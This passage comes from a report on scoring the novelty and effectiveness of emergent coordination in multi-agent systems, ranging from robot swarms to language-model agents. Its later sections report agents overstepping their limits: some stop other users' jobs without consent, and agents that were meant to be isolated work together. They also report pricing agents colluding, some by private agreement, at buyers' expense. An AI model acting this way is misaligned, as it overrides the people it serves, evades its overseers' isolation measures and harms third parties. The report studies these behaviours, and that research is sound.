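### Scoring each member or the whole team

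A team can do something new even when none of its members does. Each doorway robot has the same speed and share of crossings whether the pair alternates single crossings or takes three in a row each, so a descriptor based on those two measures is the same in both cases. A descriptor of the pair could include the average length of a turn, which differs. Conversely, a robot that learned to spin on the spot while waiting would be doing something new without changing how the pair shares the doorway.

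In *Novelty-Driven Cooperative Coevolution*, Gomes, Mariano and Christensen compared the two kinds of score. They evolved each member of a team in a separate population. To test a candidate, they put it in a team with the best candidates from the other populations and scored it by the novelty of the team's behaviour, the novelty of the candidate's own behaviour, or both. In the main experiments, all three versions also rewarded the team's performance. A fourth rewarded performance alone.

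In the first task, three predators chased a prey that could move as fast as they could. The predators could not sense one another or communicate. The team's descriptor recorded whether the predators caught the prey, how far they were from it at the end, how far apart they stayed and how long the chase lasted. Each predator's descriptor recorded whether it made the catch, its final distance from the prey and its average distance from the other predators. Gomes and colleagues set four levels of difficulty by changing how far away the prey could detect a predator, and they ran each method 30 times at each level.

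Rewarding performance alone reliably produced good teams only at the easiest of the four levels. Adding a reward for team novelty produced them at all four. Adding a reward for individual novelty instead did not reliably produce them even at the easiest level. It produced a good variety of individual behaviour, but the least variety in team behaviour of the three novelty methods. The researchers suggest that constant pressure on every population to try something different leaves its members little chance to adapt to their partners. Rewarding both kinds of novelty gave results in between.

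Two other tasks gave similar results. In one, two rovers had to find each other and use different tools on the same rock at the same time, and scoring team novelty again did best. In the other, four shepherds had to drive a sheep into a pen while keeping two foxes away, and scoring both kinds of novelty did about as well as scoring team novelty alone. Gomes and colleagues think this may be because each shepherd could do its own job, such as chasing one fox, without relying closely on the others.

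These experiments compared ways of guiding a search rather than ways of judging a finished team, but they are good evidence that novelty in the members does not make the team novel, at least when the task needs close cooperation.

Team descriptors often average over members, which can hide a division of labour. If three predators all finish 4 metres from the prey, their average distance is the same as if one touched it and the other two stayed 6 metres away. Listing the members' distances from smallest to largest separates the two cases.

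### Generic and learned descriptors for swarms

Designing a descriptor for every task takes effort and expertise. Gomes and Christensen (2013), in *Generic Behaviour Similarity Measures for Evolutionary Swarm Robotics*, tested two descriptors that need only the robots' sensor readings and motor settings.

The first descriptor counts how often robots anywhere in the swarm are in each state. A robot's state at a given moment is the combination of its sensor and motor values, each reduced to a few levels, such as low and high. Two swarms are alike if their counts are alike. The second descriptor divides the run into time windows and averages each sensor and motor value over all the robots in each window. In tasks where robots had to gather or share a charging station, both descriptors led to solutions about as good as those found with descriptors made for the task.

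Neither descriptor records which robot did what. Suppose half the robots in one swarm always work and half always rest, while in another swarm every robot works half the time. If working and resting each involve a single state, both swarms will have the same counts, so the counts won't show the division of labour. The counting method also discards states that take up less than 1% of the time. This saves a lot of computation, because the robots spent about 99% of their time in a tenth of the states they visited. But the filter might remove a brief signal at a handover, and that signal could be what is new.

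Another approach is to learn the descriptor from human judgements. Mattson and Brown (2023), in *Leveraging Human Feedback to Evolve and Discover Novel Emergent Behaviors*, simulated swarms of 24 robots. Each robot had no memory and only one or two sensors, which detected whether another robot was in line of sight. A swarm's controller was a list of wheel speeds for each combination of sensor readings, plus the angle of the second sensor if there was one.

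They drew the robots' paths from the last part of each simulation as a small greyscale image, and trained a neural network to reduce each image to five numbers. In the first stage of training, the network learned to place an image closer to a rotated and cropped copy of itself than to an image of another swarm. In the second, a person sorted some of the images into kinds of behaviour, adding new kinds when needed, and the network learned to place images of the same kind close together.

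To test the learned descriptor, Mattson and Brown used 200 labelled behaviours and checked how often it placed two of the same kind closer together than two of different kinds. For robots with two sensors, it did so 74% of the time, compared with 68% for a descriptor that experts had designed for one-sensor robots. They then ran novelty search with each descriptor and grouped the resulting behaviours. For two-sensor robots, the search found an average of 6.1 distinct behaviours with the learned descriptor and 5.1 with the experts' descriptor. For one-sensor robots, which the experts' descriptor was designed for, the difference was small (6.0 and 5.8).

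The study reports two behaviours previously unknown in robots of this kind. In one, a ring of robots circles a smaller ring. In the other, the robots follow one another round a closed path that bends inwards in places. Of these two, the search with the learned descriptor found only the nested rings, while the search with the experts' descriptor found only the bent path, and only sometimes. A search that finds nothing new may therefore be using the wrong descriptor.

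The learned descriptor can use only what the images show. Mattson and Brown note that it would miss wireless communication, for example. It would probably also miss crossing in threes, because an image of the paths through a doorway does not show the order in which the robots went through.

### Diversity within a team

Measuring novelty means comparing a team's behaviour with other behaviour, whereas measuring diversity means comparing the team's members with one another. A team in which one robot always works upstairs and another always works downstairs is diverse, but its behaviour on the hundredth day is not new. If ten identical robots all do the same thing, and no robot has done it before, their behaviour is novel but the team is not diverse.

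Bettini, Shankar and Prorok (2023), in *System Neural Diversity*, propose a measure of diversity for agents trained by reinforcement learning. It starts by comparing agents in pairs. The analyst runs the team, collects the observations its members receive, and gives each observation to both agents' policies. The difference between the two resulting distributions over actions is their Wasserstein distance, which measures how much probability one would have to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. Averaging this over all the observations gives d(i, j), the behavioural distance between agents i and j. System Neural Diversity, or SND, is the average over all pairs in a team of n agents:

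SND = 2 / (n(n − 1)) × Σ d(i, j), summed over all pairs with i < j

Suppose four agents fill two roles, with two agents in each. Agents in the same role behave identically, and agents in different roles are 1.5 apart. Four of the six pairs are 1.5 apart and the other two are 0 apart, so SND is 4 × 1.5 / 6 = 1. Bettini and colleagues found almost the same average SND, 0.98, in a simulation where four agents moved towards two goals, compared with 1.49 for two agents with a goal each.

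SND therefore falls when extra agents duplicate existing roles. If every agent has its own role and all the roles are equally far apart, SND does not depend on team size. In simulations with two to eight agents, each with its own goal, SND stayed between 1.4 and 1.5. Hierarchic social entropy, an older measure that groups similar agents and measures how evenly they are spread among the groups, rose from 1.51 to 5.21. This older measure is the better choice if eight different specialists should count as more diverse than two.

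Agents with a low SND can still do different things at the same time. If both doorway robots run copies of one policy, SND is 0, yet one goes while the other waits because they see different things. In one of Bettini and colleagues' experiments, two robots carried an uneven load through a gap. Robots that shared a policy worked out their different positions from what they observed, and did as well as robots with separate policies. The robots with separate policies had a much higher SND and coped better when the researchers added noise to the observations.

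An analyst can include SND in the descriptor used for a novelty score. A team that was unusually diverse compared with earlier teams would then count as novel in that respect. Computing SND requires access to the agents' policies, because a log records only what each agent did in its own situation, not what it would have done in another agent's.

### Novelty as improbability

An analyst can also measure novelty by how badly a model of past behaviour predicts the new behaviour, for example by calculating that behaviour's surprisal in bits. This measure still depends on a reference set, which is the data the model learned from.

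Salehi and colleagues built a version that uses two neural networks instead of storing an archive and measuring distances between behaviours. The first network has random weights that never change, and it turns each behaviour descriptor into an arbitrary list of numbers. The second learns to reproduce those numbers for the behaviours that have occurred so far. Its error should be small for familiar behaviours and large for unfamiliar ones, so the error serves as the novelty score. The computation needed for each score does not grow as more behaviours occur. But the method still needs a descriptor, and the score will be too low if the second network happens to predict well for a behaviour that has never occurred.

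Suppose earlier robots mostly took turns at the doorway, so the engineers' model assigns a probability of 0.9 to the other robot crossing next. A change of robot then carries 0.15 bits of surprise, and a repeat carries 3.32. In a log of perfect threes, where each robot crosses three times before the other takes over, two of every three crossings are repeats, so the average surprise is 2.27 bits. The table compares this log with two others, and shows what happens when the engineers give the model plenty of data from each new log and base its predictions on the previous three crossings.

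| New log | Average surprise before learning (bits per crossing) | After learning |
|---|---|---|
| Strict alternation | 0.15 | 0 |
| Threes | 2.27 | 0 |
| Coin tosses | 1.74 | 1 |

The coin tosses are much more surprising than the familiar alternation, and they stay surprising however long the model learns, because nothing in the past helps predict the next toss of a fair coin.

Random behaviour can also score highly on distance. Suppose the descriptor is the full list of who made each of 20 crossings, and the distance is the number of places where two lists differ. There are over a million possible lists. A new list of coin tosses will differ from any particular earlier one in about ten places, and will usually differ from the nearest of 100 earlier ones in four or five. Perfect threes can produce only six different lists, depending on where in the cycle the list starts. Once all six are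 in the reference set, any new run of perfect threes is at distance zero from the nearest known list. An analyst who looked only for high novelty would therefore keep choosing the random robots. A coarser descriptor, such as the average length of a turn, would help because most long stretches of coin tosses have similar averages.

### Requiring that an observer can learn

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, deal with noise by requiring learnability as well as novelty. Their definition concerns a system that keeps producing things, which they call artifacts, and an observer who tries to predict them. An artifact could be a design, a strategy or a trained agent. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting the artifact that appears at time T after seeing everything up to time t, and let E stand for the average over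 chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets both conditions:

- **Novelty.** For every t and every later T, there is a still later time T′ at which E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].
- **Learnability.** For every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

The first condition means that if the observer stops learning at any point, something harder to predict than anything so far will always appear. The second means that seeing more of the past always improves the observer's predictions of what comes later.

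Hughes and colleagues test the definition on a television that shows random noise. An observer can learn the probabilities behind the noise, but after that the average error stays the same and nothing harder to predict appears. The noise therefore fails the novelty condition, even though each picture cannot be predicted in detail. They then imagine a television that someone keeps switching to new channels, each with its own arbitrary kind of noise. A new channel can be unfamiliar, but the earlier channels do not help the observer predict it, so the system is not learnable.

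Their main positive example is AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. It played moves that professionals would have been very unlikely to choose, and people who studied its games improved their results against it. But further training kept producing versions that could beat people who had learned from the earlier ones.

A single coordination pattern can't meet this definition. Once the engineers have learned that the robots cross in threes, nothing later in the log is harder to predict. The sequence of strategies in OpenAI's hide-and-seek study is a better candidate. Someone who had seen only forts would have predicted box surfing badly, yet the strategies make sense after watching them. Hughes and colleagues allow a system to be open-ended for a limited time, which is the most that a finished experiment can show. They say that novelty began to level off after about a month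 of training for one agent trained on a huge range of simulated tasks.

Engineers can still apply the idea to a single pattern by reporting its surprise before and after their model learns from it. For threes, surprise falls from 2.27 bits to 0, which suggests an unfamiliar habit that follows a rule. For coin tosses, it falls only from 1.74 bits to 1, so most of the surprise remains. The second figure should come from a part of the log that the model did not learn from, because a flexible model could otherwise memorise the coin tosses and appear to have found a rule. A log that stays surprising is not necessarily random, since the model may be too simple. For example, a model that used only the previous crossing would miss the rule behind the perfect threes.

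The result also depends on the observer. Hughes and colleagues give the example of a system that designs aircraft. A mouse might find every design unfamiliar but could never learn the principles, an engineering student could find the designs both new and learnable, and an alien with vast knowledge of aerospace might find nothing new in them. The observer also chooses how to measure error, and so which features count, which is the descriptor problem in a different form. An observer who cares only about the number of crossings per hour will not distinguish between two orders that produce the same number.

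Even patterns that are new and learnable can be trivial. In *OMNI*, Zhang, Lehman and colleagues point out that an agent can face countless learnable tasks that are only slight variations on old ones. They propose using models of what people find interesting to choose among them. At the doorway, crossing in fours, fives or sixes would be new after threes, and easy to learn. A model of human interest might well dismiss all three, although one of them could save hours of waiting.

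## Measuring effectiveness: better than what, and for whom

Crossing the doorway in fives would be new to robots that have only ever crossed in threes, but it might not be any use. Once the engineers have chosen a party, an outcome they can count, such as crossings per hour, and a baseline, the pattern's effectiveness for that party is

effectiveness = outcome with the pattern − outcome under the baseline

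Groups of three suit the building's owner but not someone waiting for an urgent parcel, and the choice of baseline can change the result just as much.

### Four baselines

Researchers mostly use four baselines: one agent with the whole team's budget, independent agents working in parallel, a designed protocol, and the same team with the pattern blocked. If each crossing takes 4 seconds, switching robots adds 6 seconds, and errands take no time, two robots that switch after every three crossings make a total of 600 crossings an hour.

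| Baseline | Crossings per hour | Threes compared with it |
|---|---|---|
| One robot working alone | 900 | 300 fewer |
| Two robots with a doorway each | 1,800 | 1,200 fewer |
| A designed rule that makes the robots cross in sixes | 720 | 120 fewer |
| The same two robots, forced to alternate | 360 | 240 more |

The lone robot outperforms the pair because it never has to change over. That is a good reason not to buy a second robot, but it doesn't mean that crossing in threes is a bad habit for an existing pair. The owner can use the comparison with separate doorways to see how much a second doorway would help, and the engineers can use the comparison with sixes to decide whether to replace the habit with a rule. Only the comparison with forced alternation shows what the habit contributes, because the robots, the doorway and the task all stay the same.

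Even then, the answer depends on what the robots do instead. If the engineers block the threes by letting a coin toss decide who crosses next, the pair changes over after half its crossings and makes 514 crossings an hour. Compared with that, the habit adds 86 crossings an hour rather than 240. The engineers could also forbid a third crossing in a row and retrain the robots, which might settle on twos and again make 514 crossings an hour. Blocking a habit in robots that have stopped learning measures the immediate loss, and retraining them without it measures the loss that remains after they adapt.

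A block can also do harm of its own. If the engineers enforce alternation with a barrier that takes 2 seconds to open, the barrier causes some of the lost crossings. They can check this by installing the barrier, still letting the robots cross in threes, and counting the crossings again.

Comparing many teams does not replace blocking. Riedl found that a combination of synergy and redundancy predicted which groups would win a guessing game, but groups that score highly on both may differ in other ways that help them win.

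### One agent with the same budget

For language-model agents, the budget is usually counted in tokens. Ten agents that each write as much as a single agent use ten times as many tokens, and the single agent might also have done better with ten attempts.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave single agents and teams equal budgets of thinking tokens on questions that require combining several facts. They tested three families of models, and the single agents did better. Their explanation starts from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a message cannot add information about its source. If one agent reads some documents and passes a summary to another, the summary cannot contain more information about the answer than the documents did. A single agent that reads everything and makes perfect use of it is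 therefore at no disadvantage. Real agents don't make perfect use of long texts, and Tran and Kiela expect teams to become competitive when a single agent uses its text poorly or when the team uses more tokens.

*PACE* (2026) pooled 474 comparisons from eight studies in which the single agent either got several attempts or had a matched budget. Teams scored 0.042 lower on average, or about four percentage points. In the 114 comparisons that controlled thinking tokens or the number of iterations, the gap was only 0.012. In one of the pooled studies, teams did better at looking up financial information, which agents can do in parallel, and worse at software and planning tasks in which each step depends on the last.

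There are exceptions. *EvoMAS* (2026) uses an evolutionary method to design teams of agents. On a coding benchmark, its teams solved 7.7 percentage points more problems than a single agent with a matched budget. Extra tokens barely helped the single agent, which solved 70.4% of the problems with 2.7 million tokens and 71.4% when it kept trying until it had used 31 million.

These results can help someone decide whether to use a team at all. They are a poor guide to whether a particular pattern helps, since a team can coordinate well and still lose to a single agent because dividing the work adds overhead. A team can also win without coordinating, just by making more attempts.

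### The 45-agent bug search

Anthropic's search for security flaws used independent agents as its baseline. The 45 coordinating agents worked on 15 open-source projects, shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. A separate agent decided which findings were valid and new. In the baseline run, agents worked alone on parts of the code Anthropic assigned to them. Both runs used the same model, Claude Mythos Preview.

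| | Coordinating agents | Independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| Findings | 266 | 21 |
| Tokens used | 27 million | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per finding | About 102,000 | About 310,000 |

The coordinating agents appear to have been three times as efficient as the independent agents. But Anthropic had told the independent agents to look in the core directories, and roughly half of the coordinating agents' findings were outside them. Those findings may be due more to the freedom to search anywhere than to coordination.

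Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per finding within the core directories. If exactly half of the 266 findings were there, and we count all 27 million tokens against them, each finding took about 203,000 tokens, a third less than the independent agents used per finding. The true figure would be lower, because some of the tokens were used to search elsewhere. So coordination may have had some advantage, but "roughly half" is too vague, and one run of each method too few, to establish it.

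Only 12 findings were common to both runs, and Anthropic calls the methods largely complementary, but the coordinating run adds much more to the independent run than the reverse. The coordinating agents found 254 flaws that the independent agents missed. They also found more than half of what the independent agents found, so the independent run adds only nine flaws to theirs.

The comparison changed several things at once, including the forum, the peer review, the area searched and the length of the run, so it can't show how much it helped that agents specialised in particular kinds of flaw. To measure that, Anthropic could run the same 45 agents with the same budget and freedom, but make them switch to a different kind of flaw every hour. To measure the value of the forum, it could replace the forum's messages with ones from a search of unrelated projects.

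New findings are also not evidence of new coordination. The arbiter checked whether each flaw was new, not how the agents organised themselves to find it. Human security teams also divide work by speciality, so the agents may have found all 266 flaws using a familiar arrangement. Conversely, agents could invent a new way of sharing work and use it to rediscover known flaws.

### One agent for everyone, or one each

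The agents in the bug search all had the same goal. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that each served a different user, where the users competed for a shared resource. They compared these teams with a coordinator, a single agent that served every user, in four simulated environments:

- **API key.** Between 4 and 16 researchers have jobs to run overnight, and their shared budget of tokens is too small for all of them.
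- **Merge queue.** Four developers each want a fix included in a software release, but the shared test machines cannot check every fix before the deadline.
- **Clinic.** Urgent patients need appointments at a fully booked clinic, so the agents have to move routine patients and rebook them.
- **Personal assistant.** Between 4 and 16 people share a food order or a booking, and one of them makes a particular request.

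The coordinator did better than the teams in all four environments. In the personal assistant environment, it fulfilled the request about twice as often as they did. The table gives the results for two Claude models in the other three.

| Environment and measure | Model | One agent for everyone | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 64% | 30% |
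| | Sonnet 5 | 32% | 12% |
| Merge queue: share of the best possible value | Opus 5 | 92% | 81% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic: urgent patient seen in time and routine patient rebooked | Opus 5 | 84.3% | 70.5% |
| | Sonnet 5 | 74.2% | 65.3% |

Larger teams left more of the work undone. In the API key environment, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. Teams also tended to ignore priorities. When two fixes went into a release, the coordinator put the more valuable one first at least 97% of the time, while the teams did so 19% to 49% of the time.

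The coordinator could see every user's request, while the agents in a team had to share information with each other, so missing information could explain part of the gap. In the clinic, the gap nearly disappeared for some models when each patient gave all the facts in one call. GPT-5.6-terra, for example, scored 89.6% as a team and 89.9% as a coordinator. But missing information was not the main problem for Opus 5. When patients' facts were spread over several calls, some agent had all of a patient's facts by the end in 80% of the cases where the team missed that patient.

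Paliskara and colleagues also ran teams whose agents could not message each other, which comes close to the blocking baseline. In the API key environment, this cut the Opus 5 team's score from 30% to 7%, so messages added 23 percentage points. In the clinic, the silent Opus 5 team scored 81.0% and the talking team 69.5% on the runs that both completed, so messages did more harm than good. The silent agents could still read and write shared patient notes, which probably gave them much of the information they needed. Blocking all messages removes useful and harmful exchanges together, so the comparison measures only their net effect.

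The study also tested designed protocols. In the clinic, the researchers told every agent to book urgent patients the same day instead of offering an alternative, to act on information from other callers, and to book before ending the call. The Opus 5 team's score rose from 70.5% to 95.3%, well above the coordinator's. In the API key environment, teams of four and eight beat the coordinator once they had a leader told to rank jobs by value. The low scores therefore reflect habits the agents fell into without guidance rather than a limit on what a team could do.

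Some habits raised the group's score at one user's expense, so they may have been effective for the group but not for that user. In the API key environment, GPT and Qwen agents stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with this interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, because the score was the total value of the finished jobs. The counts are less certain than the scores, because a Claude model judged whether there had been consent and nobody checked its judgements against people's.

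### Patterns that work for the agents

Sometimes the people who lose are outside the group. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated from one another worked together in July 2026 and reached milestones that single agents of similar ability likely could not have reached.

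Simulated markets allow a more exact measurement, because economists can calculate what competition and monopoly would produce. Suppose two firms sell similar products. At the competitive price, neither firm can earn more in that period by changing its own price alone. If one company owned both firms, it would charge the higher monopoly price. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, measure where actual profits fall between these two points with an index called the average profit gain:

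Δ = (observed profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Δ is 0 if the firms earn what they would under competition and 1 if they earn as much as a monopoly.

The index measures the sellers' success. In one version of this market, each seller's profit rises from 22.3 under competition to 33.8 under monopoly, so the two sellers together gain about 23, while buyers lose about 39 in surplus, the difference between what their purchases are worth to them and what they pay. A pattern that moves Δ from 0 to 1 is therefore highly effective for the sellers but harmful overall.

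Calvano and colleagues used sellers that learned by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each seller could choose from 15 prices and remembered both sellers' prices from the previous period, which gave 225 possible situations. For every situation and price, it kept an estimate of long-run profit and updated it with experience. It chose prices at random at first, then increasingly chose the price with the highest estimate. The sellers had no instructions to collude and could not exchange messages.

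The sellers typically took hundreds of thousands of periods to settle down. Δ then averaged between 70% and 90%, depending on how fast they learned and how long they experimented. With the settings studied most closely, Δ was 85% for two sellers, 64% for three and 56% for four.

Calvano and colleagues stress that high prices alone do not prove collusion, because sellers might have failed to notice that a lower price would be more profitable. Economists call it collusion only when a scheme of rewards and punishments gives each firm a reason to keep its price high. The researchers tested for such a scheme by forcing one seller to cut its price for one period. The other seller cut its price in response, and in most cases both returned to their earlier prices within five to seven periods. The response made the forced cut unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

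They also tested sellers that had no memory of past prices and so could not punish anyone. This blocks the supposed mechanism while keeping the market the same. The profit gain was then modest, only slightly above what could arise from limiting the sellers to 15 prices. Most of the 85% therefore depended on sellers being able to respond to past prices. But removing memory prevents every such response, so the test does not show that punishment was the one that mattered.

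### Is it punishment?

In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026) repeated the experiment with 1,024 pairs of sellers and found the same high prices and the same response to a forced price cut. They then forced one seller to raise its price to the monopoly level, which a colluding partner should welcome. In 960 pairs, the other seller cut its price, and prices fell and recovered much as they had after the forced cut.

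The recovery was also weak evidence of a scheme. Once learning stops, the two prices in one period determine the two prices in the next. In 914 of the pairs, all 225 possible starting points led to the same final prices or the same repeating cycle, so these pairs would have returned to their usual prices after any disturbance. Even pairs with random tables of estimates returned 70% of the time, compared with 99% for the trained pairs.

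A rule that responds to every departure could still deter price cuts if no departure was profitable. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso therefore calculated the most profitable pricing plan against each seller's partner. A one-period cut lost money in 92% of pairs, in line with the original study, but the best plan raised profits by 17.5% on average. In five pairs trained with Calvano and colleagues' stopping rule, it still raised profits by 10.4%. The high prices lasted because the sellers had stopped experimenting and never discovered the better plan.

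This is strong evidence against the punishment explanation, at least for this kind of seller, but the sellers may still have been coordinating. When the researchers paired sellers from different training runs, with learning off, a similar index based on prices fell from 0.669 to 0.134. Each seller's success depended on having a partner it had trained with, as it would if the two shared a private convention. Calvano and colleagues had earlier tried the same exchange with learning on, and profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, then partly recovered as the new partners adapted to each other.

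### High prices without coordination

In other cases there may be no convention at all. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) considers firms that estimate demand from their own past prices and sales, then choose the price that looks best. Suppose two such firms happen to raise their prices at about the same time. Each loses few customers, because the alternative has also become more expensive. A firm that ignores its competitor will conclude that its customers don't mind paying more, and raise its price further. The paper proves that if the firms start by trying similar prices, they can all end up above the competitive price without punishment, messages or explicit coordination.

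Q-learning sellers can also reach high prices in more than one way. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves that under some conditions they charge a high price whatever the other seller has done, and under others they punish a price cut by returning permanently to the competitive price. The profit gain could be the same in both cases. Calvano and colleagues describe a 2008 study in which Waltman and Kaymak simulated sellers that chose how much to produce. Sellers with no memory held back even more output than sellers with memory, although they could not punish one another.

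A high Δ therefore shows that the sellers are earning extra profit, but not why. Hiding competitors' prices would help test whether coordination is the cause. Firms that ignore their competitors would carry on as before, while a pair that relied on responding to each other's prices would probably lose most of its extra profit.

### Sellers that run on language models

Language models don't need hundreds of thousands of periods to learn. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had pairs of GPT-4 agents set prices in the same kind of market for 300 periods. The agents could see up to 100 periods of past prices and leave notes for themselves, but could not communicate with each other. Their instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no suggestion that they cooperate or avoid price wars.

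One experiment compared two prompts for pricing agents that differed by a few lines. One told the agents not to take actions that undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but the profitability prompt led to higher prices and profits close to those of a monopoly. When an agent with one prompt faced an agent with the other, prices stayed above the competitive level and both earned more than they would have under competition, but the agent with the undercutting prompt charged less and earned more than its rival.

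To test what kept prices high, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with a sentence about avoiding price wars. Unlike blocking, this adds a possible cause instead of removing one. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, about 5% of the difference between cost and the monopoly price. The researchers also erased the agent's other notes, which could have affected the price by itself. But when they did the same with sentences about undercutting, the price was 0.038 lower, so erasing the notes cannot explain both results. The sentences affected prices, but an effect of this size explains only part of the gap between competitive and actual prices.

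In February 2026, Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment using GPT-5.2 and the profitability prompt. The average profit was 27.19, compared with 22.29 under competition and 33.75 under monopoly, so

Δ = (27.19 − 22.29) / (33.75 − 22.29) ≈ 0.43

The same calculation with prices gives a different result, an index of about 0.71. The average price was 1.79, between a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Profits and prices do not rise in proportion, and the average price also includes runs in which the sellers may have charged so much that their profits fell. An index based on prices, like the one Lopes de Moraes and De Losso used, is therefore not directly comparable with Δ.

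Anthropic's pricing experiment gives good evidence of an agreement but a less exact measure of its effect. Agents with a private channel agreed on minimum prices after one pointed out that they all paid 10 for the goods and that a price war would destroy their margins. But agents without the channel still matched one another's prices.

Matching prices alone would not show that anything was wrong. If sellers offer the same goods at the same cost, competition should also push their prices together, in this case to just above 10. Buyers lose only if the matched price is well above that level. To measure the private channel's value to the sellers, Anthropic would need to compare their profits with and without it. If the profits were the same, the agreement would have been real but earned the sellers no more than they could get by watching the public listings.

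## Scoring novelty and effectiveness together

A search through thousands of runs will find some patterns that are new but useless and others that work well but are already well known. An engineer who can follow up only a few needs a way to consider both scores at once. Psychologists who study creativity have the same problem, and most use what they call the standard definition, which Runco and Jaeger reviewed in 2012. It defines a product as creative if it is both new and valuable, where "valuable" can mean useful, effective or suited to the task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Creativity* (2023) explains that novelty alone isn't enough because something can be new but worthless, such as a meaningless string of letters.

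Some philosophers object that a new method of torture could be creative even though it has no value. Paisley Livingston replies that a creative product only has to be effective as a means to its intended end. On that view, a pricing habit that enriches sellers at their customers' expense can count as effective, as long as the analyst says for whom.

### How much the designers already knew

Simonton (2021), in *Scientific Creativity*, adds surprise as a third condition and multiplies the three together:

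c = (1 − p) × u × (1 − v)

Here c is the creativity of an idea, p is the probability that a person would think of it at the outset, u is how useful it turns out to be, and v is how much the person already knew about its usefulness. All four range from 0 to 1. Suppose an idea has p = 0.05 and u = 0.8. If v = 0.9, then c = 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.076. If v = 0.1, then c = 0.95 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.684. The second score is nine times the first, although the idea and its results are the same.

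Simonton defines these numbers from the problem solver's point of view and ignores what others later think of the idea. To apply the formula to a multi-agent system, we can use the designers' point of view instead. Then p is the probability they assigned to the pattern before the run, and v is how sure they were that it would help if it occurred.

The doorway engineers gave runs of a fixed length a probability of 10%, so p is 0.1. To put usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, they could set forced alternation (360 crossings an hour) at 0 and crossing without any changeovers (900) at 1. Runs of three, at 600 crossings an hour, then have a u of 0.44. If the engineers had already worked out that longer runs save time, v might be 0.9 and c would be 0.04. If they had never thought about it, v might be 0.1 and c would be 0.36.

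Without v, an idea that nobody knew was useful would score the same as one that people knew was useful but ignored. Simonton calls the second case irrational suppression, because someone who knows that an idea works has no good reason to avoid it. In a multi-agent system, this case need not be irrational, because the people who know that the idea works are not the agents who would carry it out. For example, engineers can be sure that crossing in batches saves time and still doubt that training will lead robots to do it.

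The designers should write down v and p before the run. *Creative Outcome as Implausible Utility* (Tsao, Ting and Johnson, 2019) offers a version that multiplies an idea's utility by learning, estimated from how much beliefs about that utility change once the idea has been tried. In this version, learning depends mostly on surprise.

Simonton multiplies the factors because an idea that completely fails on one of them should score zero. A perpetual motion machine may be ingenious, but its usefulness is zero because it can't work. Noba, a publisher of psychology teaching material, gives the examples of reinventing the wheel, which is useful but not original, and a reinforced concrete parachute, which is original but not useful.

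Simonton also argues that multiplying the factors gives a more realistic spread of scores, with most ideas close to zero and a few scoring highly. If the factors were added, most ideas would be moderately creative, and highly creative ideas would be about as common as uncreative ones. This is a reasonable argument about scientists' ideas, but it doesn't show that the three factors should count equally. Minh Kim notes that no formula for combining originality and effectiveness has won wide agreement, and proposes defining the component scores separately from their weights. If analysts publish the component scores, readers can apply their own weights.

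### Four ways to rank the same patterns

Suppose the engineers have scored four patterns from 0 to 1 on novelty and effectiveness. They could add the scores, multiply them, or require at least 0.5 on both. They could also use the Pareto rule, which keeps every pattern that no other pattern beats. One pattern beats another if it scores at least as high on both and higher on at least one.

| Pattern | Novelty | Effectiveness | Sum | Product | At least 0.5 on both? | Kept by the Pareto rule? |
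|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.09 | No | Yes |
| B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.25 | Yes | Yes |
| C | 0.1 | 0.95 | 1.05 | 0.095 | No | Yes |
| D | 0.6 | 0.45 | 1.05 | 0.27 | No | Yes |

C and D tie for the highest sum, D has the highest product, only B meets the minimum, and the Pareto rule keeps all four.

Adding makes sense when a gain on one score can make up for a loss on the other, for example when a company knows how much it would pay for each. Adding is a poor way to find coordination that is both new and effective, since C comes joint top although it is hardly new. Changing the weights doesn't help much. If novelty counts for 75% of the total, A comes top although it barely works, and if novelty counts for 25%, C comes top. D comes top on its own only if the weight on novelty is between 50% and about 54%, and B can't come top at any weight.

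Multiplying is better suited to a claim that needs both qualities, but the result depends on where zero lies on each scale. Suppose the engineers switch to a tougher baseline, which lowers every effectiveness score by 0.3. B's product is then 0.10 and D's is 0.09, so B overtakes D. The sums would all fall by the same amount and stay in the same order. However, sums depend on the range of each scale. If the engineers scored effectiveness out of 10 instead of 1, it would dominate the sums, while the products would stay in the same order.

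A minimum is useful when there is a real threshold, such as the smallest saving that would justify changing the software. But tiny differences can decide the result. D misses the minimum for effectiveness by 0.05, which may be less than the measurement error.

The Pareto rule is good for shortlisting patterns when people disagree about the weights. It would drop a pattern that scored 0.4 on both novelty and effectiveness, because B and D score higher on both. But the most novel pattern always survives, however useless it is. A pattern in which robots tossed coins to decide who crossed could therefore stay on the shortlist indefinitely if randomness scored highly on the novelty measure.

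### Searching for new behaviour that also works

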